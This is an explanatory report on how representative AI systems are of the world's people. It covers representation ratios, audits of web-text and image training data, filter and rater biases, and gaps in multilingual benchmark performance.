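# How Representative AI Systems Are of the World's People, and How This Is Measured

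## What would it mean for an AI system to be representative?

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models, and people across the world use them to write, study, look things up and ask for advice. The models learn from text and pictures that people put online, and from ratings that some people give to the models' answers. The people who supply this material are not a cross-section of humanity, and researchers have tried to measure the mismatch in various ways. They often ask whether a system or its data is "representative", but the word has several meanings, and a system can do well on one of them and badly on another.

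### From web text to chatbot

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers shape how it responds, using example answers, ratings from humans or other AI systems, and practice tasks. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) write in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, while post-training governs how people access that knowledge and can push the answers toward certain preferences. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news story about an international scientific assessment.

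People enter this process in several roles. Some write the training text. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists the training data for its Claude Fable 5 model as public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that software generated. Web crawlers collect whatever internet material they find, without sampling it to represent humanity. Other people are raters. In a 2018 count that Mihalcea and colleagues cite, 75% of the workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks such as labelling data, were in the United States and 16% were in India. Users take part when developers learn from their reactions or rank models by their votes.

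Text may also be about people who had no part in writing it. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets, records both the country a dataset describes and the country where its makers work. If a German university compiles a dataset about Kenya, its subjects are Kenyan and its producer is German.

### A word from statistics and politics

Statisticians once disagreed about whether a part of a population could stand for the whole. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the formal proposal to 1895, when Anders Nicolai Kiaer told the International Statistical Institute that a well-planned partial survey could yield an "approximate miniature" of a population. Some colleagues thought this dangerous. By the 1920s most had accepted sampling and were arguing about how to choose the sample. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative"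 to the method of sampling and estimation instead of to the sample itself. On this view, researchers may deliberately include a disproportionately large number of people from a small group, provided they know each person's chance of selection and correct for it afterwards.

The word "representative" has an older use in politics, where it came to mean standing for other people. In 1967, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin described "representativeness" as a matter of likeness, in which a representative stands for others by resembling them. George Gallup drew on both traditions in the 1930s and 40s, when he promoted his opinion polls as science and as a way to give ordinary people back their voice, although businesses, newspapers and parties were major customers.

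Chasalow and Levy warn that the word "representative" lends authority even when it is unearned. There is some evidence that AI researchers use it loosely. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, and the papers did not use the term consistently. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, read 108 papers that introduced datasets at a major 2021 conference. Sixty-six described their data as covering a varied population, only 15 described it as a miniature of the population, and 10 simply asserted that it was representative.

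### Five claims in one word

Somebody who calls an AI system representative could be claiming any of these:

1. The data is proportional: each group's share of it equals the group's share of the population.
2. The data has coverage: it holds enough material about or from every group to learn from, whatever the shares.
3. The system performs equally well for every group.
4. The model's answers to questions of opinion match the spread of opinion in a population.
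5. People feel represented: they judge that the system reflects or takes account of people like them.

Data can have some coverage and still be far from proportional. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), an audit of two large open collections of web text, found material for every combination of region and cultural topic it checked, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than a hundred. Whether the combinations with the least text have enough is a separate question, which depends on what a model has to learn from them.

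A simple count of questions can also overstate how well a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) covers a country. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, 128 of them about Colombia. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that 117 of those 128 ask when a municipality was founded, and traced the 117 to a single contributor. A model could answer all 117 correctly and know almost nothing else about Colombia.

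A model can also perform equally well across groups without matching their opinions, or match their opinions without performing equally well. A chatbot might handle tax questions as accurately in Hindi as in English, but when asked in either language whether grown children should live with their parents, give the answer a young graduate in California might give rather than one that reflects Indian opinion. Another model could reproduce the exact split of Indian opinion on family life and still garble a Hindi question about tax. In one vignette from Mihalcea and colleagues, an 11-year-old Romanian boy asks for male role models and is given the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, on the grounds of his historical importance. The model in that story has learned something about Romania but lacks a Romanian's judgement of it.

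Feeling represented by a study is not evidence of who was in its data. Chasalow and Levy recount an example from 1929, when *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, became a bestseller. A newspaper declared its picture representative of millions of Americans, and readers recognised themselves in it. But Helen and Robert Lynd, who wrote the study, had excluded Black residents from their results, even from a table on whether schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth.

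Better data can also come with less connection to the people in it. From the 1860s American farmers volunteered as crop reporters, and the Department of Agriculture valued them for their good judgement, not for being typical. Probability sampling eventually replaced earlier methods that had proved inaccurate. It also ended the long relationships between farmers and officials, so that "representativity had replaced participation", in a phrase Chasalow and Levy quote. None of the five claims involves giving people a say in what an AI system does.

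### Representative of whom?

The usual measure of proportionality is the representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of the dataset ÷ group's share of the target population

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the documents equals its share of the people. A group that makes up 10% of the people but wrote 0.5% of the documents has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.05, so it wrote a twentieth of its proportional share.

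Real ratios can be this lopsided. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, examined 458 tasks from competitions in which teams build AI to read medical scans. Against world population, North America had a ratio of 15.9 and Europe 7.9, compared with 0.5 for Asia and 0.1 for Africa. (A task can use data from several continents, so the shares add up to more than 100% and all the ratios run a little high. The gap between North America and Africa is far too wide for that to explain.)

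Dividing a group's share of a sample by its share of a reference population gives different results depending on which population is used. Medical researchers have argued about this choice for longer than AI researchers have, because they use the same ratio to check who takes part in clinical trials. Batchelor, Coylewright and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Representation in Cardiovascular Device Clinical Research*, divide by a group's share of the patients for whom a device is intended, and treat a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate. *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?* (2026) divides by census figures instead. The choice can change whether a trial counts as representative. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* reports that Black people make up 22.9% of Americans with the most common form of glaucoma,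 but they are about 14% of the US population. A glaucoma trial with 14% Black participants would therefore score about 1 against the population and about 0.6 against the patients.

A chatbot's representativeness could be judged against at least four populations: everyone alive, everyone online, everyone who uses the system, and everyone it affects. Suppose a language community supplies 1% of a model's training text, and its speakers are 4% of the world's people, 2% of internet users and 0.5% of the chatbot's users. Its share of the text is a quarter of its share of the world's people, half its share of internet users and twice its share of the chatbot's users. The community is therefore badly underrepresented, somewhat underrepresented or overrepresented, depending on which population is used.

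If developers measure a chatbot against its own users, as they may find natural, the ratio for speakers of a language can rise because the chatbot works badly in that language. Some speakers will leave, which raises the ratio for those who remain. The choice of target makes a large difference for Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. English makes up 76.3% of the Arena conversations that Zahra and colleagues studied, against 25.9% of internet users by the estimate they cite. These figures give English a ratio of about 3, though such estimates are rough. Measured against the Arena's own conversations, the ratio would be 1 by definition.

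Counting internet users also leaves out much of humanity. Mihalcea and colleagues put people with limited or no internet access at 37% of the world's population. AI will still affect some of them through an employer or clinic that uses it. This is the argument for making everyone affected by AI the target population, and Chasalow and Levy note that projects which invite the public into AI design usually have that population in mind. It is the hardest population to count, because somebody has to decide who is affected and how much.

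The population an AI system should represent depends on how the system is used. A tool for one hospital should represent that hospital's patients, including those who rarely manage to get an appointment. For a general chatbot sold worldwide, everyone alive is a reasonable starting point. A measure of representativeness is nearly useless without a stated population.

### When a proportional share is too little

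Even if the target is settled and the data matches it exactly, small groups may still be poorly served, because a proportional survey sample includes few of their members.

If a group makes up 1% of a population, a proportional sample of 10,000 people will include about 100 of its members and 9,900 others. When the sample is used to estimate what share of each would answer yes to some question, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share and n is the number of people asked. For a share near 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points for the small group and about 1 point for everyone else, so the survey could distinguish 50% from 53% among the majority but could barely distinguish 50% from 60% in the small group. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, reducing it to 1 point for the small group takes about 9,600 of its members, which requires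 a proportional sample of about 960,000 people.

The cheaper solution is to give up proportionality. If a survey interviews 5,000 people from each side, the margin of error for each is about 1.4 points. Researchers can still describe the whole population by weighting the small group back down to 1%, as Neyman's approach allows. The overall estimate is then slightly worse, with a margin of 1.4 points instead of the proportional sample's 1 point.

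Coverage works this way too, but it sets a minimum count for each group rather than a share. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites a rule of thumb of 20 to 50 cases for each small group. That minimum is low, since with 30 cases the margin of error in the example above would be 18 points.

Training a model can involve a trade-off similar to the one in estimating a percentage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained simple models to predict Californians' incomes from census data in which 0.9% of people were Native American. One model learned from a proportional miniature of about 31,000 people, and another from a coverage sample of the same size, which favoured unusual cases. The miniature gave the lower overall error, 0.79 against 0.83, but the coverage sample reduced the measured gap between predictions for White and Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16. A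 second measure, which allows for actual income, also improved with the coverage sample. This matters because actual incomes differ too, so a smaller gap in predicted income isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

More data about a group does not always help, though. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all members of disadvantaged groups from the training data in seven datasets of personal records and medical images, then compared how often the models correctly gave members of each group a positive result. In most of the datasets, the gap between groups barely changed. On one set of income records, removing 80% of the women left the gap almost unchanged (0.08 to 0.09), and only removing all of them raised it to 0.21. Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners had the same effect as removing every woman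 from the data.

An experiment that Shahbazi and colleagues describe suggests when missing data matters. Classifiers learned the outline of a cat from points scattered over a picture. When the points around one ear were missing, they wrongly assigned 54% of the cat's points in that area to the background, compared with under 5% overall. Removing a patch far from the outline made little difference, because the surrounding points were enough to fill it in. Women's incomes may be like that second patch if education and working hours predict them much as they predict men's. A language is more like the ear, because no amount of English will teach a model the vocabulary of Yoruba. The finding of Ceccon and colleagues therefore probably applies more to groups who share a language than to groups who don't.

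## Does the training data reflect the world's population?

Training data is far from reflecting the world's population. In the large open image collections researchers have examined, the United States, Britain and Canada have almost nine times their proportional share, while Africa has about a fifth of its share. Text is harder to trace to a place, but English is by far the most common language in the open text collections, and some poor regions appear in them mostly through English rather than their own languages. The data for later stages of training has much less cultural content than web text, although the main audit of this decline probably overstates it.

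### Who is online, and in what language

People who never go online write none of the web text that models learn from. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of humanity, use the internet and that 2 billion do not. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside, and 79% among men and 74% among women.

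If everyone online contributed the same amount of text, a group's representation ratio would be its rate of internet use divided by the world's rate. The ratio would be 0.42 (32 ÷ 76) for people in low-income countries, 1.22 for people in high-income countries, and 0.97 for women. Unequal access alone would therefore produce a roughly threefold gap between high-income and low-income countries, and anything much larger needs another explanation. One possible explanation is the quality of access. The average mobile subscription uses 20 GB of data a month in high-income countries and 3.4 GB in low-income ones, and people who ration their data probably publish less.

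Online text is also unevenly distributed across languages. W3Techs (2026), a service that tracks web technology, found that 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify are in English, 6.1% in Spanish and 6.0% in German, although Spanish has several times as many speakers as German. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) also puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, and reports that the languages of low- and middle-income countries have too little text online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) adds that English has a disproportionate share of the high-quality text.

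OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet, disputes the figure of one half. Its *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. The group argues that earlier methods overstated the share of English because they neglected sites with versions in several languages. For example, if a hotel chain has an English home page and the same pages in nine other languages, a method that records one language per site counts the whole site as English, while a method that counts pages counts only a tenth of the site as English.

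Whether English is overrepresented on the web depends on the counting method. Zahra and colleagues cite English's share of internet users as 25.9%. Relative to that share, English has a representation ratio of 1.9 by the W3Techs count and 0.85 by OBDILCI's. Developers train models on the pages that crawlers collect and filters keep. Neither count measures these collections, and the share of English varies from one collection to another.

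### Tracing web text to a region

The leading laboratories do not publish their full training data, so outsiders study open collections and assume that the closed ones are broadly similar. Many open collections are built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its operators acknowledge that it overrepresents English. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains filtered English pages from that archive, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages. Together they hold 30.9 billion documents.

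About 84% of those documents are in English. *FineWeb-CLaR*, the audit of these two collections, does not state that share, but it can be calculated from the totals the audit gives for smaller samples of the English part. Hugging Face built and filtered the two collections separately, so the share reflects both its choices and what is on the web.

Web pages seldom record where their writers live, so the audit inferred a region from the web address in two steps. The first step was to build a reference table of 1.3 million address patterns, such as a site's name or its name plus the first folder, from Common Crawl archives going back to 2008. For each pattern, the audit combined weighted votes for a country from several clues, including a country ending such as .de, the language declared in a page's code and the language reported by its server. A pattern entered the table if one country received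 at least 70% of the votes, and was rated high-confidence if that country received 90% consistently across several crawls.

They then ran each document's address through a fixed series of checks, stopping at the first that identified a country. They looked first for an explicit country setting in the address, then for a match in the table, then for a country hint such as the "jp" in airbnb.com/jp, and finally for a country ending. They ignored endings that are widely used outside the places they belong to, such as .ai (Anguilla) and .tv (Tuvalu).

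Only 25.6% of documents were assigned a region, and only 7.7% were assigned one with high confidence. This is largely because many web addresses have generic endings such as .com, which belong to no country. Common Crawl found such endings on 55% of addresses in one 2025 crawl. Based on the sample totals, about 19% of English pages were assigned a region, compared with 58% of pages in other languages.

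The audit's counts by region almost certainly understate the American share. Its largest locale (a language as used in one country) is British English, with 1.33 billion documents. This is probably because British sites often use .uk while American sites mostly use .com, rather than because Britain publishes more English than the United States.

The labels also agree poorly with other signs of location. The researchers sampled 1,000 web addresses at each level of confidence and compared each label with the server's country and the country declared in the page's code. High-confidence labels matched the server's country 22% of the time and the declared country 41% of the time, while low-confidence labels matched them 17% and 10% of the time. A mismatch does not always mean the label is wrong, since an Egyptian recipe site might use a .com address and a French hosting company while declaring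 its language as Egyptian Arabic. But none of these clues shows where the writer lives, and a label at best indicates a country that the page has some connection with.

### Some text about every region, but how much?

The audit's most hopeful finding is that every broad region has some text on every cultural topic. The researchers divided the world into 19 regions and culture into 14 topics, such as dialects, norms and morals, and artifacts. All 266 combinations of region and topic passed a threshold of 50 documents.

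That result is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers sorted documents into topics. They grouped similar documents automatically and estimated how well each group fitted each of the 14 topics. The estimates differed little between topics. The best-fitting topic received an average weight of about 12%, when an even split would have given each topic 7%. Part of every group is therefore counted towards every topic, so a region with a lot of text on any one topic will appear to have some text on all 14.

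The topic labels are also unreliable. Two people who sorted 100 groups by hand often disagreed, and on the 85 groups where they could settle on a label, the final automatic label matched theirs 22% of the time. The researchers tested how much this matters by scrambling the labels at that error rate a thousand times. All the broad regions still passed on every topic, as expected, since even the smallest combination of region and topic had hundreds of thousands of documents.

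Results for single locales are much less stable. With the flat estimates, about 10% of locale-topic combinations had fewer than 50 documents. When the researchers instead assigned each group of documents entirely to its best topic, just over half did. Chichewa, which millions of people speak in Malawi, had 546 documents in total and fewer than 50 on every topic.

Passing the threshold is also weak evidence that a locale's own people wrote the text. In a third of the locales that the researchers analysed for topics, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 locales, all the documents came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations. Such documents add to a country's count even if nobody there wrote them.

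In an earlier version of the audit, several regions had no text on some topics, and the entire Caribbean appeared blank. These gaps arose because the researchers, to save effort, had used all of the non-English text but only about a fiftieth of the English. When they switched to the full data, the number of English documents linked to the affected regions rose about fiftyfold, and the gaps disappeared.

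The switch added no text in the regions' own languages, because all of that text was already counted. A model can learn a good deal about Cameroon from English pages, but not Cameroon's languages. The main non-English languages of the Caribbean and of Middle Africa supply about 5% of the documents linked to each region, compared with 60% in Central America and 76% in Central Asia. The share is less than 1% in Oceania, although English is the main language of Australia and New Zealand.

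The number of documents per person still varies widely between regions. Oceania has 719 million English documents for fewer than 50 million people. Middle Africa, with more than 200 million people, has 20.5 million English documents and 1.6 million in its own main languages. Even allowing for the rough labels, Oceania has roughly a hundred times as many documents per person, far more than the threefold gap we would expect from differences in internet access.

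Text in the same language also differs between countries. The researchers compared the mix of topics in locales that share a language, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic differed by 0.079, and Indian and American English by 0.071. These differences are small on this scale but much larger than those between random splits of a single locale, which were almost always below 0.002. A collection can therefore contain a lot of Arabic text but little that reflects Morocco.

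Even where text exists, nobody may be testing what models learn from it. The researchers also catalogued 277 benchmarks that test cultural knowledge or values, and found none for 21% of the combinations of region and topic. The Caribbean lacked a benchmark on 11 of the 14 topics and Central America on 10. Language varieties with a lot of text can also lack benchmarks. British English had none on 8 topics, and Bosnian as used in Bosnia, with 3 million documents, had none specific to its region.

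### Where the pictures come from

Captions make photographs somewhat easier to trace to a place than text. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three open collections of pictures with English captions, the kind that image generators learn from. They chose 20 common subjects, such as houses, kitchens, beaches and wedding dresses, and took up to a million captions per subject from each collection.

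A language model picked out any place names in a caption, looked up possible matches in a geographic database and then chose a country. The last step needs judgement, because "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. On 5,000 real captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the model's country labels were correct, and it found 93% of the countries the researchers had labelled. A separate program discarded pictures that did not show the subject, such as a photo of a family whose caption mentions their house.

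The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Dividing these by approximate shares of world population, from United Nations estimates, gives the representation ratios:

| | Share of captions | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and Canada | 48.0% | 5.5% | 8.7 |
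| South America | 1.8% | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.8% | 19% | 0.2 |

Africa has twice as many captions as South America but fewer per person, because it has more than three times as many people. The three English-speaking countries have more than 40 times as many captions per person as Africa.

A country's total GDP predicts its share of captions better than its population does. Across the three collections, the correlation between a country's number of captions and its total GDP was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the collection that the researchers studied most closely, the correlation was only 0.34 with the number of internet users, 0.26 with population and 0.22 with GDP per person. These figures are consistent because total GDP is population multiplied by GDP per person. A small rich country has few people to take pictures, while the many people in a large poor country have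 less money to travel, trade and advertise. Houses were an exception, with a correlation with GDP of only 0.28.

Population is not the ideal target for every subject. Landlocked countries, for example, have few beaches. For eight subjects, such as hotels and roads, Basu and colleagues therefore compared each country's share of the pictures with its share of the real things. On average, the share of pictures was less than two-thirds of the real share for 34% of countries and more than one and a half times the real share for 32%. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

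The regional mix of images depends heavily on the language of their captions. South America accounted for 1.8% of images with English captions and 26.4% of those with Spanish captions, though Europe's share of the Spanish set was still larger, at 40.9%. A developer who trains only on images with English captions discards most of the South American images on the web.

All of these shares leave out captions that name no place, which make up 55% to 58% of English captions and more than 80% of those for kitchens. The origins of those pictures are unknown and may well differ from the rest. An American shop selling kitchen cabinets to Americans has less reason to mention the country than a travel photographer in Kenya does. If that pattern is common, the true American share is higher than the measured one.

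A country can have more pictures than another in the training data but less variety among them. Norway appeared more often than Mexico in the main collection, but its pictures were mostly of mountains, views and bridges. The Mexican pictures covered a wider range of themes, including unflattering ones such as police and migrants. A model's output can also be less varied than its training data. When prompted for cars in India, Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early image generator, tended to produce old and battered ones, although its training photographs of Indian cars varied widely.

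### What filters remove

Before training, developers filter crawled web text to remove spam, duplicates, pornography and text they judge to be low quality. Each of these filters can remove some people's writing more often than others'.

The best-known evidence comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which examined C4, a collection that Google made from Common Crawl. Google's engineers had deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This rule removed 42% of the documents that were probably in African American English, 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, and 6% of those in English associated with White Americans. The engineers had not set out to filter by dialect, but filtering by a list of words doesn't distinguish an insult from a word that a community uses casually or about itself.

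These percentages describe one rule applied to one collection. Developers have since moved to more elaborate filters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much today's filters remove. But any filter still has to judge the quality of writing by some standard, and it risks removing writing that is far from that standard.

Software that identifies languages can also exclude text from training data. Since 2018 Common Crawl has labelled its pages with a program that recognises 160 languages. In 2025 it had lists of websites in 42 less common languages, contributed by volunteers, that a native speaker still needed to check. The program could not recognise seven of those languages. A developer who uses the labels to find pages in one of the seven will get none, however many the crawler collected. Developers who keep only pages whose language the software identifies with confidence may also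 lose text that mixes two languages, as many bilingual people write online.

### After pretraining

Post-training uses much smaller datasets, which developers choose more deliberately. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the data at each training stage relates to culture. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten open datasets, counting an item as cultural if it involved things like customs, values, stereotypes, food, holidays or local names.

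Four of the datasets represent the main stages of training. Instruction data contains example requests with good answers, preference data contains answers with ratings, and reasoning data contains problems with worked solutions. The last column shows the share of each dataset that is mathematics, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Stage | Dataset | Cultural content | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
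| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | under 1% |
| Instruction | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 42% |
| Preference | UltraFeedback | 18% | 4% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 89% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage, but their figures rise from 12% in the instruction data to 18% in the preference data. Mathematical items account for the difference, and without them both datasets come to between 18% and 19%. The researchers left out the programming and tool-use sections of the instruction data because they contain almost no cultural content, so the figure for that data is somewhat high.

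Differences in subject explain only part of the large drop in cultural content after pretraining. If the instruction data had the same mix of subjects as the web text but kept its own rate of cultural content within each subject, about 26% of it would be cultural. That is twice the actual figure but still far below the web text's 65%. In the humanities and arts, for example, 88% of web documents are cultural, compared with 49% of instructions.

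Some of this remaining drop probably comes from the method. The researchers labelled whole documents for web text, which could be several thousand words long, but only the user's request for post-training data, because they assumed that a cultural answer needs a cultural question. A long web page is more likely to mention a festival or a town than a one-line request is. A user might also ask how to plan a wedding, without naming a country, and get an answer full of American customs. The method would count that item as having no cultural content, even though it teaches the model to treat American weddings as normal.

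The 65% figure also describes something like an average across 80 languages, rather than the text a typical model is trained on, which has far more English. The researchers took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each of its other languages, so English made up only about an eighth of the sample.

People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Three annotators labelled a subset of the items in each of several languages, and their agreement on the cultural labels ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the majority of the annotators ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. The labels can also be generous, with nearly 95% of translation requests counted as cultural, including one to put a scene about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. These problems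 can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 65%, so the contrast between web text and reasoning data is real, but differences of a few points mean little.

It is unclear how much cultural content the later stages of training need, since a geometry proof is much the same everywhere. For comparison, 24% of items in a collection of chatbot conversations donated by users had cultural content, twice the share in the instruction data and about thirty times the share in the reasoning data. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether models forget what they learned about cultures during pretraining or merely learn nothing new in the later stages.

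The same audit measured which countries' cultures the web text describes. Among the English cultural documents that the model could match to a place, 18% concerned the United States, 8% India and 4% Britain. In Spanish, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico. Mexico has well over twice as many people, so Spain had about six times as many documents per person. In Portuguese, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal, but Brazil has about 20 times Portugal's population, so Portugal had about three times as many per person.

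India was the most common location overall in the web text. This must be partly because the researchers sampled 10,000 documents in each language, and many of those languages are spoken in India. But India also ranked first in the instruction data, which the researchers did not sample by language, so the sampling does not fully explain the result.

Adding languages increased the number of places represented, but the share of cultural content did not keep rising. Translation helps even less. For example, translating a set of mathematics problems into 50 languages makes the dataset multilingual but adds no cultural content.

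### Who rates the answers

In UltraFeedback, the preference data in the table, an AI system, rather than people, rated the answers. Asking whether the raters are representative therefore makes little sense, except as a question about that system and the people whose text and judgements shaped it.

When developers use human raters, they seldom say who the raters are. The 2018 count, which found that most Mechanical Turk workers were American, covers only one marketplace. Companies now hire raters in many countries through contractors, and a rater in Nairobi who follows a rulebook from California may be applying Californian judgements rather than Kenyan ones. Raters' nationality is therefore an imperfect guide to whose preferences a model learns.

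Some researchers have tried to collect more representative data. Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded their backgrounds and asked them to rate answers from 21 language models in about 8,000 conversations. They matched their US and British samples to the census. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in half of the items in PRISM and 68% of those in the Aya Dataset, for which a large multilingual community of volunteers wrote the requests.

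PRISM is a large advance in knowing who the raters are, but it has few participants for the number of countries it covers. An even split would give 20 participants per country, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for any one country. The American and British samples were much larger, so most other countries had fewer than 20 participants. PRISM and Aya are also much smaller than the datasets developers more commonly use. PRISM has about 8,000 items and Aya about 200,000, while Dolci Instruct has more than 2 million.

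Developers can also learn from the reactions of ordinary users, who are no more evenly spread. Mahler and colleagues report that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. People in high-income countries are also about three times as likely to be online, so the gap per inhabitant is closer to 150 times. On those figures, a developer who learned equally from every user's reactions would get about 150 times as much feedback from the average person in a high-income country as from the average person in a low-income one. The comparison covers only one chatbot, and use has spread since then.

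## Do models serve people in all languages and regions equally well?

Models still serve people unequally, but on exam questions the gap between languages has narrowed quickly. Claude's best score in Yoruba is now 98.5% of its score in English, up from about 65% in early 2025. But the exam was translated from English, and cheaper models probably do worse. Cultural coverage is also uneven. In tests that asked about food, festivals or history without naming a country, models from 2025 and earlier gave answers about the United States, Japan and a few other countries far more often than about Nigeria or Indonesia.

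### How far other languages lag behind English

MMLU, for years a standard test of what language models know, is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Professional translators have put it into 14 other languages, so developers can ask a model the same question in English and in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Benin. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, lists scores for four Claude models as percentages of each model's score in English, so 100% means no gap.

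The table below follows four languages through successive versions of that page. The first column is converted from the raw scores Anthropic gave in early 2025, the second comes from Anthropic's figures for a later generation, and the third shows the best of the four models in the latest version.

| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.1 | Best model in latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 89.3% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
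| Bengali | 85.9% | 95.7% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 80.3% | 98.5% |

The gap is wider for weaker models. The lowest-scoring of the latest four reaches 87.0% of its English score in Yoruba and 94.0% in Swahili. The Yoruba figure is a big improvement on the 52.7% reached by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the middle generation. Small models are cheaper to run, so free apps and schools with little money are likely to use them.

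Percentages of the English score also make the remaining gap look smaller than it may feel to a user. If the weakest model gets 90% of the English questions right, 87% of that score is about 78% right in Yoruba, which means more than twice as many mistakes. If the best model scored 95% in English, its error rate would rise only from 5% to about 6.4%.

Some of the improvement comes from how Anthropic ran the test. The latest scores use the highest effort setting, which lets a model reason at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no such setting. Anthropic also excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model failed to answer, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score. The best model's Yoruba and English scores differ by less than that, 1.5 points, so they are close, but their ranking may not be reliable.

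Older results from OpenAI show that better English scores don't automatically bring other languages along. For its GPT-4o model, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and speakers of five African languages to develop tests, including a translation of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. OpenAI reported these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Yoruba |
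|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 6.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 was barely better than that in three of the four African languages shown. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the gap between English and Yoruba actually grew, from 53 points to 58, before GPT-4o cut it to 29. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's 6.1% in Amharic is far worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer at all.)

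Anthropic also reports averages over many more languages for its more recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, gives an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU, a version of the exam in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 93.6%. Such an average can hide weak performance in a single language, since scoring 20 points lower in Chichewa than in every other language would reduce it by only about half a point. The *System Card* also warns that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

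Fable 5.1's small gain over Fable 5 may also be noise. In June, Anthropic reported 93.2% for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The scores of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ by as much as those of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Why a translated exam can miss local failures

Translating an exam keeps the questions the same across languages, so if a model answers a chemistry question correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili, the language is the most likely cause. But the exam's writers chose the questions for English speakers, and many of them had Americans in mind. A translated exam can therefore include questions about the US Constitution, although a Kenyan student is more likely to need help with the Kenyan constitution. A model could answer every translated question correctly without knowing anything about Kenya's constitution.

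Translated tests can also use easier language than people really write, because professional translators produce careful, standard prose. A Nigerian trader may mix Yoruba with English and leave out the tone marks that distinguish one word from another. MMLU's English questions have also been public for years. If a model's training data included a question and its answer, the model may answer the translated version correctly from memory, which would raise its score without making it more useful to the trader.

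Locally written tests avoid some of these problems. INCLUDE draws questions in 44 languages from regional school and professional exams, and MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. In Anthropic's June results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE and 92.9% on MILU, compared with 93.2% on Global MMLU. By September, Fable 5.1 had reached 93.0% on MILU.

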